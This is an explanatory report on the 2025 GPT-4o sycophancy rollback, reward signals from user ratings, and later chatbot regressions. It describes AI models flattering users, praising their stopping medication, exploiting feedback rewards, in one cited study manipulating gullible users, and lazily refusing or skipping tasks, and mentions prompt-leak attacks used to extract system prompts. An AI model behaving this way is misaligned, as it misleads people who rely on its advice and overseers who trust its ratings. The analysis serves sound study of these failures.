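Other complaints came from everyday use. A Reddit user called DepthHour1669 wrote about a friend who was asking ChatGPT for help with relationship problems. The user thought ChatGPT had once been fairly good at this, but said it now confirmed the friend's every negative thought and recommended breaking up. Goldman (2025) describes a milder case in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. When she asked for feedback on an outline, ChatGPT called her ideas "amazing" and "a game-changer". She enjoyed the praise until she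 began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

Nobody else could have repeated these conversations, and the story about the friend is secondhand. The accounts are still valuable because they concern advice that people wanted and might have followed, whereas nobody was going to invest in the novelty gift. Both writers also compared the new behavior with the old behavior they remembered, while a single absurd reply includes no such comparison.

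### How the examples spread

Ordinary users on Reddit and X posted most of the examples first, and better-known people then shared them. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reposted a screenshot of DepthHour1669's complaint with a warning about manipulation. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for 72 hours in November 2023 when its board briefly removed Altman, wrote on Sunday that companies were tuning their models to please people whatever the consequences, and that this was dangerous. Journalists collected the posts and sometimes added their own experiences, as Goldman did. By 30 April, several journalists had contacted Willison.

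Shear and Delangue gave the complaints a larger audience and some authority, but hardly any new evidence. Delangue's repost drew more attention to a secondhand story about one friend but did not make it more reliable. Repetition can also make one report look like several. For instance, SiliconANGLE, the BBC and Live Science all covered the same Reddit conversation about medication, and Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) cited the BBC.

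The complaints also weren't all about the same thing. Entrepreneur included a 27 April post in which Claire Vo complained about relentless cheerfulness, but she was writing about GPT-4.1, a different OpenAI model. Shear insisted that Microsoft's Copilot had the same problem. One participant in the forum thread found GPT-4o unchanged except that it was chattier.

### The change to the system prompt

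McLaughlin's announcement suggested that the system prompt was to blame, saying that OpenAI had launched the update with a "system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had now "found an antidote". Because OpenAI did not publish its system prompts, Willison asked online whether anyone had copies from before and after the change. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had obtained both with prompt leak attacks, which trick a chatbot into repeating its hidden instructions.

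*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows how the instructions changed. In the earlier prompt, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences as the conversation went on, and to "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." OpenAI replaced this passage with "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user. Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery," and also asked for professionalism and "grounded honesty". A chatbot may invent instructions when someone asks for them, but OpenAI later commented on the line about the user's vibe, which suggests that the leaked text was genuine.

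OpenAI later said that the line in the prompt about the user's vibe had not caused the flattery, and other observers reported that the line had been there for much longer than the problem had existed. The line had seemed a plausible cause because a model that matches the mood of someone who claims to be a prophet might well agree with them. Pliny's copies showed what the company had changed but not what had gone wrong, because an instruction can suppress a behavior that comes from somewhere else.

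In this case the sycophancy came from training. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, stresses that OpenAI had released new model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any text. A system prompt doesn't change the weights, only how likely each reply is. OpenAI could therefore change the prompt overnight for all users, and reverse the change just as easily if it made things worse. But the trained tendency to flatter remained, and the new instruction worked against it.

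How well a system prompt instruction works depends on the behavior. It can probably stop a chatbot from calling every question brilliant, but it is less likely to help the chatbot judge when a user is wrong and say so tactfully. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's model behavior team, made a similar point while answering questions on Reddit after the rollback, calling system prompts too blunt a tool for this kind of nuance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned Goldman that a model instructed not to be sycophantic may learn to avoid sycophancy only when it would be obvious. Subtler flattery would then continue without the absurd replies that had alerted outsiders.

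There is little public evidence of how well the change worked. AISafetyMemes posted the exchange about radio signals on Monday, after OpenAI had rewritten the prompt. If the conversation also took place that day, the new instructions had not prevented a very bad reply, but the conversation may have taken place earlier. Users also disagreed about how well the new model followed their own instructions. One X user said it ignored them, while a forum participant found that those instructions could make it less chatty.

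The repairs also made it harder for outsiders to check the weekend's examples. Someone who tried a prompt from Reddit on Monday might get the new model with the new instructions. By Tuesday afternoon, free accounts had the older model, but paid accounts might not.

### More examples than tests

Of the four phases of a user audit, initiation and awareness-raising took place almost entirely in public. People came across the flattery in their own chats, posted it and prompted others to look. Many also hypothesized publicly about the cause. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, compared the update to New Coke, the reformulated soft drink that people rejected after it did well in taste tests. She guessed that flattering answers won when OpenAI showed people two replies side by side, but that users came to hate flattery once it was everywhere. Others suspected a deliberate strategy, including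 a user in another forum thread, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, who argued after the rollback that OpenAI had trained the model to flatter people so that they would stay longer.

Piper's guess was fairly close to OpenAI's own explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But testing any of these explanations required OpenAI's training records and A/B results, so the company made the diagnosis internally. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that several teams met in an improvised war room at its San Francisco offices on Monday, reviewed what had gone into HH, and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

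Users could have tested whether the behavior itself was common, but they mostly added new examples. ChatGPT reportedly saw "potential" in a café that would serve soggy cereal, and it reassured a user who claimed to have saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats. These prompts were tests of a sort, since users wrote them to see how far the chatbot would go. But users mainly looked for an even sillier idea that ChatGPT would praise, whereas in the Twitter cropping case they had modified each other's pictures to rule out particular explanations.

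The collected screenshots showed that the new model could produce these replies, but they were much weaker evidence of how often it did. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If only one in a million of them received a ridiculous reply and posted it, there would still be 500 examples on Reddit and X. The complaints were more convincing because people could ask ChatGPT about something of their own and see the flattery for themselves. These checks were informal and mostly unrecorded, but they gave doubters better evidence than another screenshot would.

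The claim that the April update had made GPT-4o more sycophantic had the least public evidence. ChatGPT users could not test it properly because they could no longer choose the old version. Tim Duffy, a developer, created syco-bench, a benchmark for comparing sycophancy across models, but VentureBeat mentioned it only in its article on the rollback, after OpenAI had confirmed the fault.

The fault was also unusually easy to recognize. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, said people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". If the flattery had been subtler, detecting it might have required the controlled comparison that nobody carried out.

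### Did the complaints cause the reversal?

OpenAI writes that it spent the two days after the rollout monitoring "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", and that by Sunday the problem was clear. "User feedback" could mean thumbs ratings, messages to the company, posts on Reddit or all of these. In its first explanation, OpenAI also thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". A company has reasons to say both that it watches its own data and that it listens to its customers, and we can't tell from either statement what OpenAI would have done if nobody had posted anything.

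By Thursday, OpenAI's expert testers had already said that something about the model felt off, but the company released it anyway because users in the A/B test liked it. The public complaints over the weekend were new. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that people in the test had preferred HH, but that OpenAI's "most vocal users hated it" once it was released. Altman's post on Sunday addressed the fault that people were complaining about.

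The full release also gave OpenAI private data from far more people than the A/B test had. Thumbs-down ratings may have jumped, or staff may have noticed the flattery in their own chats. OpenAI's two explanations contain no figures from that weekend, so outsiders cannot tell whether its internal signals would have been enough to prompt the rollback on their own.

The March update also drew complaints about flattery, though apparently fewer, and OpenAI left it in place and later returned to it. This is consistent with the size of the outcry making the difference. But the April version was also worse, and its internal data may have looked worse too. Two updates are too few to separate the effect of the publicity from the effect of the fault itself.

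Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought OpenAI made the change intentionally and reversed it only because of the reaction. He thinks they were wrong and that it was a training and evaluation error. When he talked with people who shape model behavior at the leading companies, he found that they were not thinking about keeping users engaged. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give some reason to doubt this, at least for OpenAI as a whole. They report that by April the rate at which people came back to ChatGPT had become an important measure at the company, and that HH did well on it.

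But even if Lambert is right about the intent, the complaints could still have caused the reversal by alerting OpenAI to an honest mistake. If the flattery was an accident that OpenAI's measurements had missed, the company needed outside complaints more than if it had planned the change and already knew what the model would do.

The posts most plausibly gave OpenAI a reason to believe its own testers. Some employees had been discussing the model's sycophancy in a dedicated Slack channel before the release, so the complaints confirmed an existing worry. The company might eventually have acted on it without any publicity, but it seems much less likely that it would have done so by Sunday, within days of overruling its testers.

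## Why did OpenAI's tests pass a model that drew complaints within days?

OpenAI put each update through offline evaluations, safety evaluations, an A/B test and hands-on testing by its own experts before releasing it to everyone. Only the experts gave any warning about the April model. On 2 May, three days after restoring the earlier version, the company explained what it thought had gone wrong in training and why its checks had not stopped the launch.

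### A reward for pleasing users

OpenAI builds an update from many small adjustments to training. Its engineers test each adjustment separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it. In April the adjustments included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought the combination might have made the model sycophantic.

One of the changes was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Adding it was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable replies, and in what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Outsiders cannot check this explanation because OpenAI did not disclose what the primary signal measured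 or how much weight either signal had.

Some invented numbers show how changes that look harmless alone could tip the balance together. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs have weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the total rewards are:

- honest reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w
- flattering reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

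The flattering reply wins when 0.7w is greater than 0.2, which happens when w is above about 0.29. Suppose w starts at 0.20 and two separate changes each add 0.05. With either change alone, the honest reply still wins, by 0.70 to 0.675. With both, the flattering reply wins by 0.69 to 0.68. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would have found nothing wrong with either.

Even a reward lead of 0.01 can make a model flatter users much more often, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In their idealized version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. With only two possible replies, the odds of the flattering one rise by a factor of e^(β × lead). If the model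 originally flatters 20% of the time and the lead is 0.01, harder training on the same rewards raises that share to about 22% when β is 10, 40% when β is 100 and 83% when β is 300.

The same mathematics also limits the effect, because training has very little to amplify in a model that almost never agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favored agreement and that this shifted the model's behavior in every setup they tried. They cite OpenAI's account as consistent with their theory, but that doesn't test the theory on ChatGPT. They also study only agreement with false beliefs, which is narrower than the gushing that users complained about.

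Lambert reads OpenAI's account similarly. He thinks the company probably trained a separate model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that this prediction was too easy to exploit. He argues that when training combines several rewards, it will always optimize the simplest one. He also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. People click thumbs-down out of frustration, but he suspects a thumbs-up is more closely tied to replies that bait users into engaging.

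### How new was the signal?

OpenAI's two explanations don't fit together very well. On 29 April, it said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models. Three days later, it described them as an additional signal. Willison (2025) was surprised that this seemed to be the first time OpenAI had used the ratings in this way, since it had collected them for a couple of years. Both statements can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings less directly, but it doesn't say so in either post.

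Later reporting suggests that user preferences shaped GPT-4o from the beginning. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes a method OpenAI called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed users two replies side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. People who worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. But one of these versions did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

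This success encouraged engineers to keep using such signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. The sources are anonymous, and an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances user feedback against expert review and extensive testing. If the sources are right, the thumbs signal in April extended an approach that had already worked, which would help explain why nobody treated it as new and dangerous.

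### Do people's ratings reward flattery?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public collection in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the two replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and estimated how well each feature predicted the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the more truthful reply.

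Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, also tested the preference model that the company had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. A preference model learns to imitate human choices, then scores replies during the chatbot's training. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote replies that either corrected the user or agreed persuasively. The model scored the persuasive agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreement still scored higher 45% of the time. Human judges also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

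The human judges did not hold the misconceptions, and the researchers did not let them look anything up, so those who chose the sycophantic reply were convinced by a false argument rather than pleased to hear they were right. Someone who rates ChatGPT's reply to their own question may feel both effects. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply, especially if that person is the user. Thumbs feedback always comes from the user who wrote the prompt, so the experiment may understate how much such feedback rewards flattery.

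Human ratings are not the only cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. Although some forms of sycophancy increased during that training, Sharma and colleagues concluded that the earlier stages of training had probably contributed too.

Newer evidence makes the simple explanation look weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) graded replies in three datasets of human choices by how much they agreed with the user. It also recorded whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophancy. Its main measure is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

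| Collection | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site comparing models | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three, the most common result was a tie. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data show no general preference for flattery, and that the result depends on who is choosing and what the researchers ask of them. Their automated grader matched human judgments about 92% of the time, so the smallest gaps may mean little.

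The Chatbot Arena figure is the most relevant to OpenAI because GPT-4o had done so well on that site, later renamed LM Arena, and its visitors vote much as ChatGPT's users do when they see two replies. When someone was wrong about a moral question or a quarrel, these voters favored the more validating reply by a wide margin. The overall gap was much smaller, but even that could matter if Shapira and colleagues are right about amplification. The two papers are compatible, because a company that trains hard on people's preference for agreement can get a very agreeable model even if that preference is weak on average.

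Removing flattering examples from the training data may not prevent this. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model became more sycophantic after training on pairs in which the preferred replies agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.93% against 6.41%). The signal appears to be spread thinly over many pairs, with no blatant example to delete. The experiment used replies from other models, not thumbs feedback, so it is weak evidence about the cause in April, but it suggests that inspecting the data would have been a poor substitute for testing the finished model.

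### What each check measured

OpenAI tested the finished model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. A version called HH was the clear favorite in an A/B test of these, and the company's own experts then tried it.

The offline evaluations covered math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI says the results generally looked good, including those on behavior, but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as whether the model mirrored users or encouraged emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

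It is hard to excuse this problem as unforeseeable. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already ruled out sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Sharma and colleagues published theirs the following year. In one part of that test, they asked five chatbots, including two of OpenAI's, for feedback on the same argument, poem or math solution several times, sometimes saying they had written it and sometimes saying they hadn't. All five gave warmer feedback when the user claimed to have written the text or to like it.

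With that test, the doubters inside OpenAI would have had a number to weigh against the favorable ones, though it might not have stopped the launch. Earlier versions of GPT-4o also flattered people, so OpenAI would have had to compare the new version with the old one and decide how large an increase was unacceptable.

Memory makes offline testing harder because a standard test leaves out whatever ChatGPT has stored about a user. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found such an effect in tests of 14 models. Placing a matching user profile just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A test without profiles would miss this, and Lambert points out that a company can hardly invent enough profiles to represent everyone.

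OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users trying to get the model to do direct harm. Someone who shares a bad business plan is not malicious and is not asking for anything forbidden. OpenAI also tested its models' answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide and health. It does not explain why these tests did not reveal the problem with a model that would congratulate people on giving up medication. Perhaps the test questions asked for medical information, whereas those users announced a decision and waited for a reaction. The company also measured some other misbehavior, such as deception, but mainly to track its progress.

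The A/B test came closest to ordinary use. It covered thumbs ratings, choices between two replies, and usage patterns. HH did well on both preference and daily return. The preference result was much weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI had used thumbs feedback both to train the model and to judge it. If users tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings will make the model flatter them, and it will then score well on the test. The test could show that the training had succeeded in pleasing people, but it couldn't show whether that was a good aim.

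Choosing one model from several candidates may have made this worse. Shapira and colleagues prove that picking the highest-scoring of several replies amplifies any trait that is overrepresented among the top-scoring replies. The same should apply to picking a model. If some candidates flattered people more than others and the test favored flattery, OpenAI would have tended to pick a more flattering one, even if nobody wanted that.

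The figures on daily return are just as ambiguous. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often why people return, but they may also return because a chatbot makes them feel brilliant, and a count of daily visits can't distinguish between the two. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, recalled that tracking such figures was controversial when OpenAI began doing it in early 2023.

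### Why OpenAI overruled its testers

The remaining check was what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Experienced model designers talk to a new model at length and judge whether it feels helpful and respectful. This is meant to catch problems that the automated tests and the A/B test miss, and in April it partly succeeded.

Accounts differ on how specific the testers' doubts were. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. That behavior is sycophancy, which the team had a Slack channel to discuss. Perhaps the team raised the concern there but never in a formal report. If so, the decision-makers may have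 heard only that something about the tone was wrong, which is much easier to dismiss.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few subjective impressions. It sided with the test users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Willison thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

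Lambert is more sympathetic. He estimates that a company looks at hundreds of signals before a release, and that nearly all of them were favorable in this case. AI researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, so they tend to trust numbers over feelings. He also writes that models often seem odd in some way, and that it can be very hard to tell what, if anything, is wrong. He quotes Jeff Bezos's rule that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because people have probably measured the wrong thing.

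Whether that rule applies here depends partly on how often OpenAI's testers have doubts about updates that turn out fine, which the company has not revealed. Overruling them in April was reckless if they rarely object, but an ordinary decision that went badly if they complain about every second update. OpenAI is open to criticism either way, because its offline evaluations didn't measure sycophancy and its A/B test rewarded it, so the favorable results gave no reason to think the testers were mistaken. OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples and built a small test from them before the launch.

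### Why did ratings and complaints disagree?

Users' ratings helped make the model sycophantic, and users in the A/B test preferred it, but other users' complaints exposed the fault within days of the release. These reactions may have differed because people disagreed with each other, changed their minds over time, or were answering different questions.

The simplest explanation is that some users liked the model and others complained about it. Joanne Jang of OpenAI said on Reddit that some users had liked the outgoing, emoji-filled personality, particularly for brainstorming and design, while others found it off-putting or cringeworthy (VentureBeat, 2025). An A/B test that averages over both groups can favor a model that a large minority dislikes. If 60 users in 100 prefer the model, it wins the test, and the other 40 may include nearly everyone who later complains on Reddit. Training has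 a similar problem. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that when the type of user is hidden, learning from preferences optimizes for an average over all types.

Some evidence supports this explanation, because some users clearly liked the model and others disliked it. We can't tell how much it explains unless OpenAI publishes how opinions were split in the A/B test. The test should already have included a sizable group who disliked the model, unless the small sample missed them.

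OpenAI gave a different explanation in its first post. It said it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Flattery may be pleasant at first and tiresome later, much as Goldman, the Fortune (2025) reporter, enjoyed ChatGPT's praise until she began to doubt it. But complaints spread over the first weekend, while people in the A/B test had been coming back more often. That test must have run for at least a few days to measure daily return, so if the novelty simply wore off, their visits should have started to fall.

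This objection is not decisive, because the number of flattering replies someone has read may matter more than the number of days, and a heavy user can read fifty in an afternoon. Some users were already tired of the previous version's flattery. OpenAI could test this explanation by checking whether each person's ratings of the new model fell with use, but it has not published such figures. In its second, longer post, OpenAI put much less emphasis on time.

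A click and a complaint also record different judgments. Someone who clicks thumbs-up has just read one reply to their own question and usually has nothing to compare it with. Someone who writes a complaint has thought about the reply, remembered earlier ones and perhaps looked at other people's. Seeing other people's replies can change how a user judges their own. Suppose ChatGPT tells a user that their business plan is genius. The user may reasonably be pleased and click thumbs-up. If they then see ChatGPT call the novelty gift on a stick genius too, they will realize that the praise for their own plan was worthless, which they could not have learned from the first reply alone.

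This accounts for the speed of the reversal better than the other explanations do. Screenshots began to circulate only after the full release, and one day was enough for people to compare them. It would also explain why the A/B test didn't reveal the problem, since each participant saw only their own conversations and probably didn't know they had a different model. Asking users to choose between two replies is slightly better than asking for a thumbs rating because it involves a comparison, but each user still sees only praise for their own idea.

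The figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer some indirect support. Visitors to Chatbot Arena favored validating replies to invalid moral claims, while annotators in the Community Alignment study, who may have seen their task as judging values, slightly favored less validating ones. But the two groups were different people rating different replies, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. That would take an experiment in which the same people rate a reply twice, once when they receive it and again after seeing what the chatbot told others.

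Probably no single explanation is enough. Some of the disagreement must come from differences between people, since some users still liked the model after the outcry. For the flattery, the difference between a click and a considered judgment seems more important, because few people want praise from a chatbot that calls every idea brilliant.

### Were the complainers a minority?

The users who complained may well have been unrepresentative, since those who complain loudest are not a random sample. If most people preferred the new version of GPT-4o, OpenAI withdrew it to satisfy a small number of users on Reddit and X. Other campaigns show that a small group can make itself heard. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less effusive model in August 2025, angry users persuaded Altman to restore it for paying subscribers, and Fortune (2026) describes those still fighting to keep it the following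 year as a small group.

The objection is strong when the complaint is about taste. If 60% of users enjoy emojis and exclamation marks, it isn't obvious why the other 40% should decide for everyone, and a choice of personalities would suit both. The objection is much weaker when a reply is false or dangerous. Most users never told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication, so their approval of the model doesn't show whether it should have congratulated those who did.

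An average can also hide this kind of harm almost completely. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes a small model trained on feedback from simulated users of a therapy chatbot. Only 2% of these users were easy to manipulate, and their backgrounds hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize them from such hints and gave them harmful replies, which they rated highly, while it behaved normally with everyone else. User ratings in an A/B test of this model would not have revealed the harm, because the only users who received harmful replies liked them. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o learned to single people out in this way.

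## How often are users right that a chatbot has changed?

Nobody has collected every claim by users that a chatbot had changed, so we can't calculate how often they are right. A complaint is usually documented only if a company confirms it or a researcher takes an interest. Mistaken complaints that died out after a day are missing, as are correct ones that no company investigated. But we can compare the better-documented complaints by what users claimed, what evidence they had and what turned out to be true.

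### Faults that Anthropic's tests missed

In early August 2025, users of Claude began to report worse replies. Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when the reports had persisted and become more frequent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, traced the decline to three faults in the infrastructure that runs Claude.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages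 tended to go to the same wrong server, so one user could have repeated problems while a colleague using the same model noticed none, and both would be reporting accurately.

The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Claude picks each next word from a list of likely candidates, and the third fault sometimes dropped the most likely one. The same prompt could work perfectly on one attempt and fail on the next.

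Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers. After removing the third fault from one model on 4 September, however, the company noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fit the same fault, and removed it there too.

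Users were right that Claude's replies had become worse. Anthropic said it never lowers quality in response to demand or server load, but outsiders can't check that claim. The whole explanation for the decline comes from the company, though it is unusually detailed and unflattering.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

A similar dispute, mainly about Claude Code, began in March 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes a widely shared analysis that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She found that between late February and early March, Claude went from reading several files before changing anything to editing almost at once, and that it made more mistakes and needed more correction. She linked this to a reduction in "thinking", the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code,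 replied that she was probably misreading some of the data, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning.

On 23 April, about seven weeks after it began looking into the reports, the company published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which identifies three causes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
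- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. Claude was supposed to discard its old reasoning once, when the user returned, but it went on discarding it at every turn. It kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction to keep replies short, including a limit of 25 words between actions. It withdrew the instruction four days later, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

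Willison (2026) concluded that two months of complaints had been based on real problems, although the models had not caused them. Laurenzo's main claim is therefore well supported, but the decline she described began in late February, before any of these changes. Cherny had also mentioned "adaptive thinking", introduced in early February, which lets the model determine how much to reason. That might explain the earlier part of the decline, but Anthropic does not list it as a cause.

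Many people, including some competitors, accused Anthropic of weakening Claude on purpose because it was short of computing power. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models. But it deliberately lowered the default effort setting to medium, having found in its own tests that intelligence was slightly lower at that setting. It did this to shorten long waits and make users' allowances last longer. It announced the change inside the product and later called the decision the wrong tradeoff. The accusers had no evidence that a shortage of computing power was the motive, but they were right that the company had knowingly given up some quality.

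Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the problems. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal changes made it harder to see. Anthropic says users made the diagnosis possible by sending feedback or posting specific, reproducible examples.

### When one reply is enough

Some faults are obvious without counting how often they occur. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Its replies appeared publicly beneath people's questions, so readers could see that nobody had asked about South Africa, without having to trust a cropped screenshot. But again, only the company could identify the cause, and within about two days xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt.

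The Thai characters in Claude's replies were almost as clear a sign of a fault, since no ordinary request in English would produce them. ChatGPT's goblins were less clear, because one goblin could be a harmless figure of speech. They are evidence of a fault only when they keep turning up in replies about other things.

### GPT-4's "laziness"

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, giving short answers, refusing some tasks, or explaining how to do the work instead of doing it. The evidence was mostly anecdotal. CIO Dive quotes Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, as saying his informal testing suggested the claim might be true. OpenAI replied in December that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that any change was unintentional. It added that a model can get worse on only a subset of prompts, which makes the problem hard to detect. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting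 lazier over the holidays?* reports that some users noticed refusals only after Thanksgiving, at least 12 days after the last update.

This gap encouraged the "winter break" hypothesis, which did not require any update to the model. It held that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. A developer, Rob Lynch, tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 954 times through the API, with a system prompt that said it was May in half the trials and December in the other half. Willison (2023) reports that the average response length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. If the date had no effect, a difference that large would arise less than once in four million experiments.

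Others could not reproduce Lynch's result. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (2023) reports that Ian Arawjo found no difference, and that he objected to Lynch's statistical test because the reply lengths did not follow a normal distribution. This objection is fairly weak, because averages of 477 replies usually approximately follow one even when the individual lengths don't. BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes a failed replication, possibly the same one, with only 80 replies per month. Its p-value was 0.089, so if there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time.

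A sample of 80 was too small to settle the matter. Lynch's averages and p-value imply a standard deviation of roughly 630 in reply length. With that much spread, an experiment with 80 replies per month would detect a true gap of 212 only a little more than half the time. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the difference was small and could well be due to chance. Lynch's own result is unlikely to be due to chance, but he used only one prompt, and the effect may not extend to others. Even if it does, a reply that is 5% shorter is very different from a refusal to do the work.

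There was better evidence for the laziness itself. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, from the makers of aider, a programming tool that uses language models, describes a test of 89 tasks that tended to make GPT-4 Turbo write comments like "add logic here" in place of code. The November model did this on 12 of the tasks, and asking it to present its edits in a different format made such comments much less common. The same model could therefore be lazier for one person than for another, depending on the software they used.

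In January 2024, OpenAI released a new version that it said was meant to reduce laziness, but aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that it seemed lazier overall. In February, Altman wrote that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). Both could be right, since aider tested the API and Altman was talking about the chat product. aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) reports that an April model was lazier still, and winter is an unlikely explanation for that. OpenAI had accepted that users were describing a real fault, but it never identified the cause in its statements.

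### A change in behavior mistaken for a loss of ability

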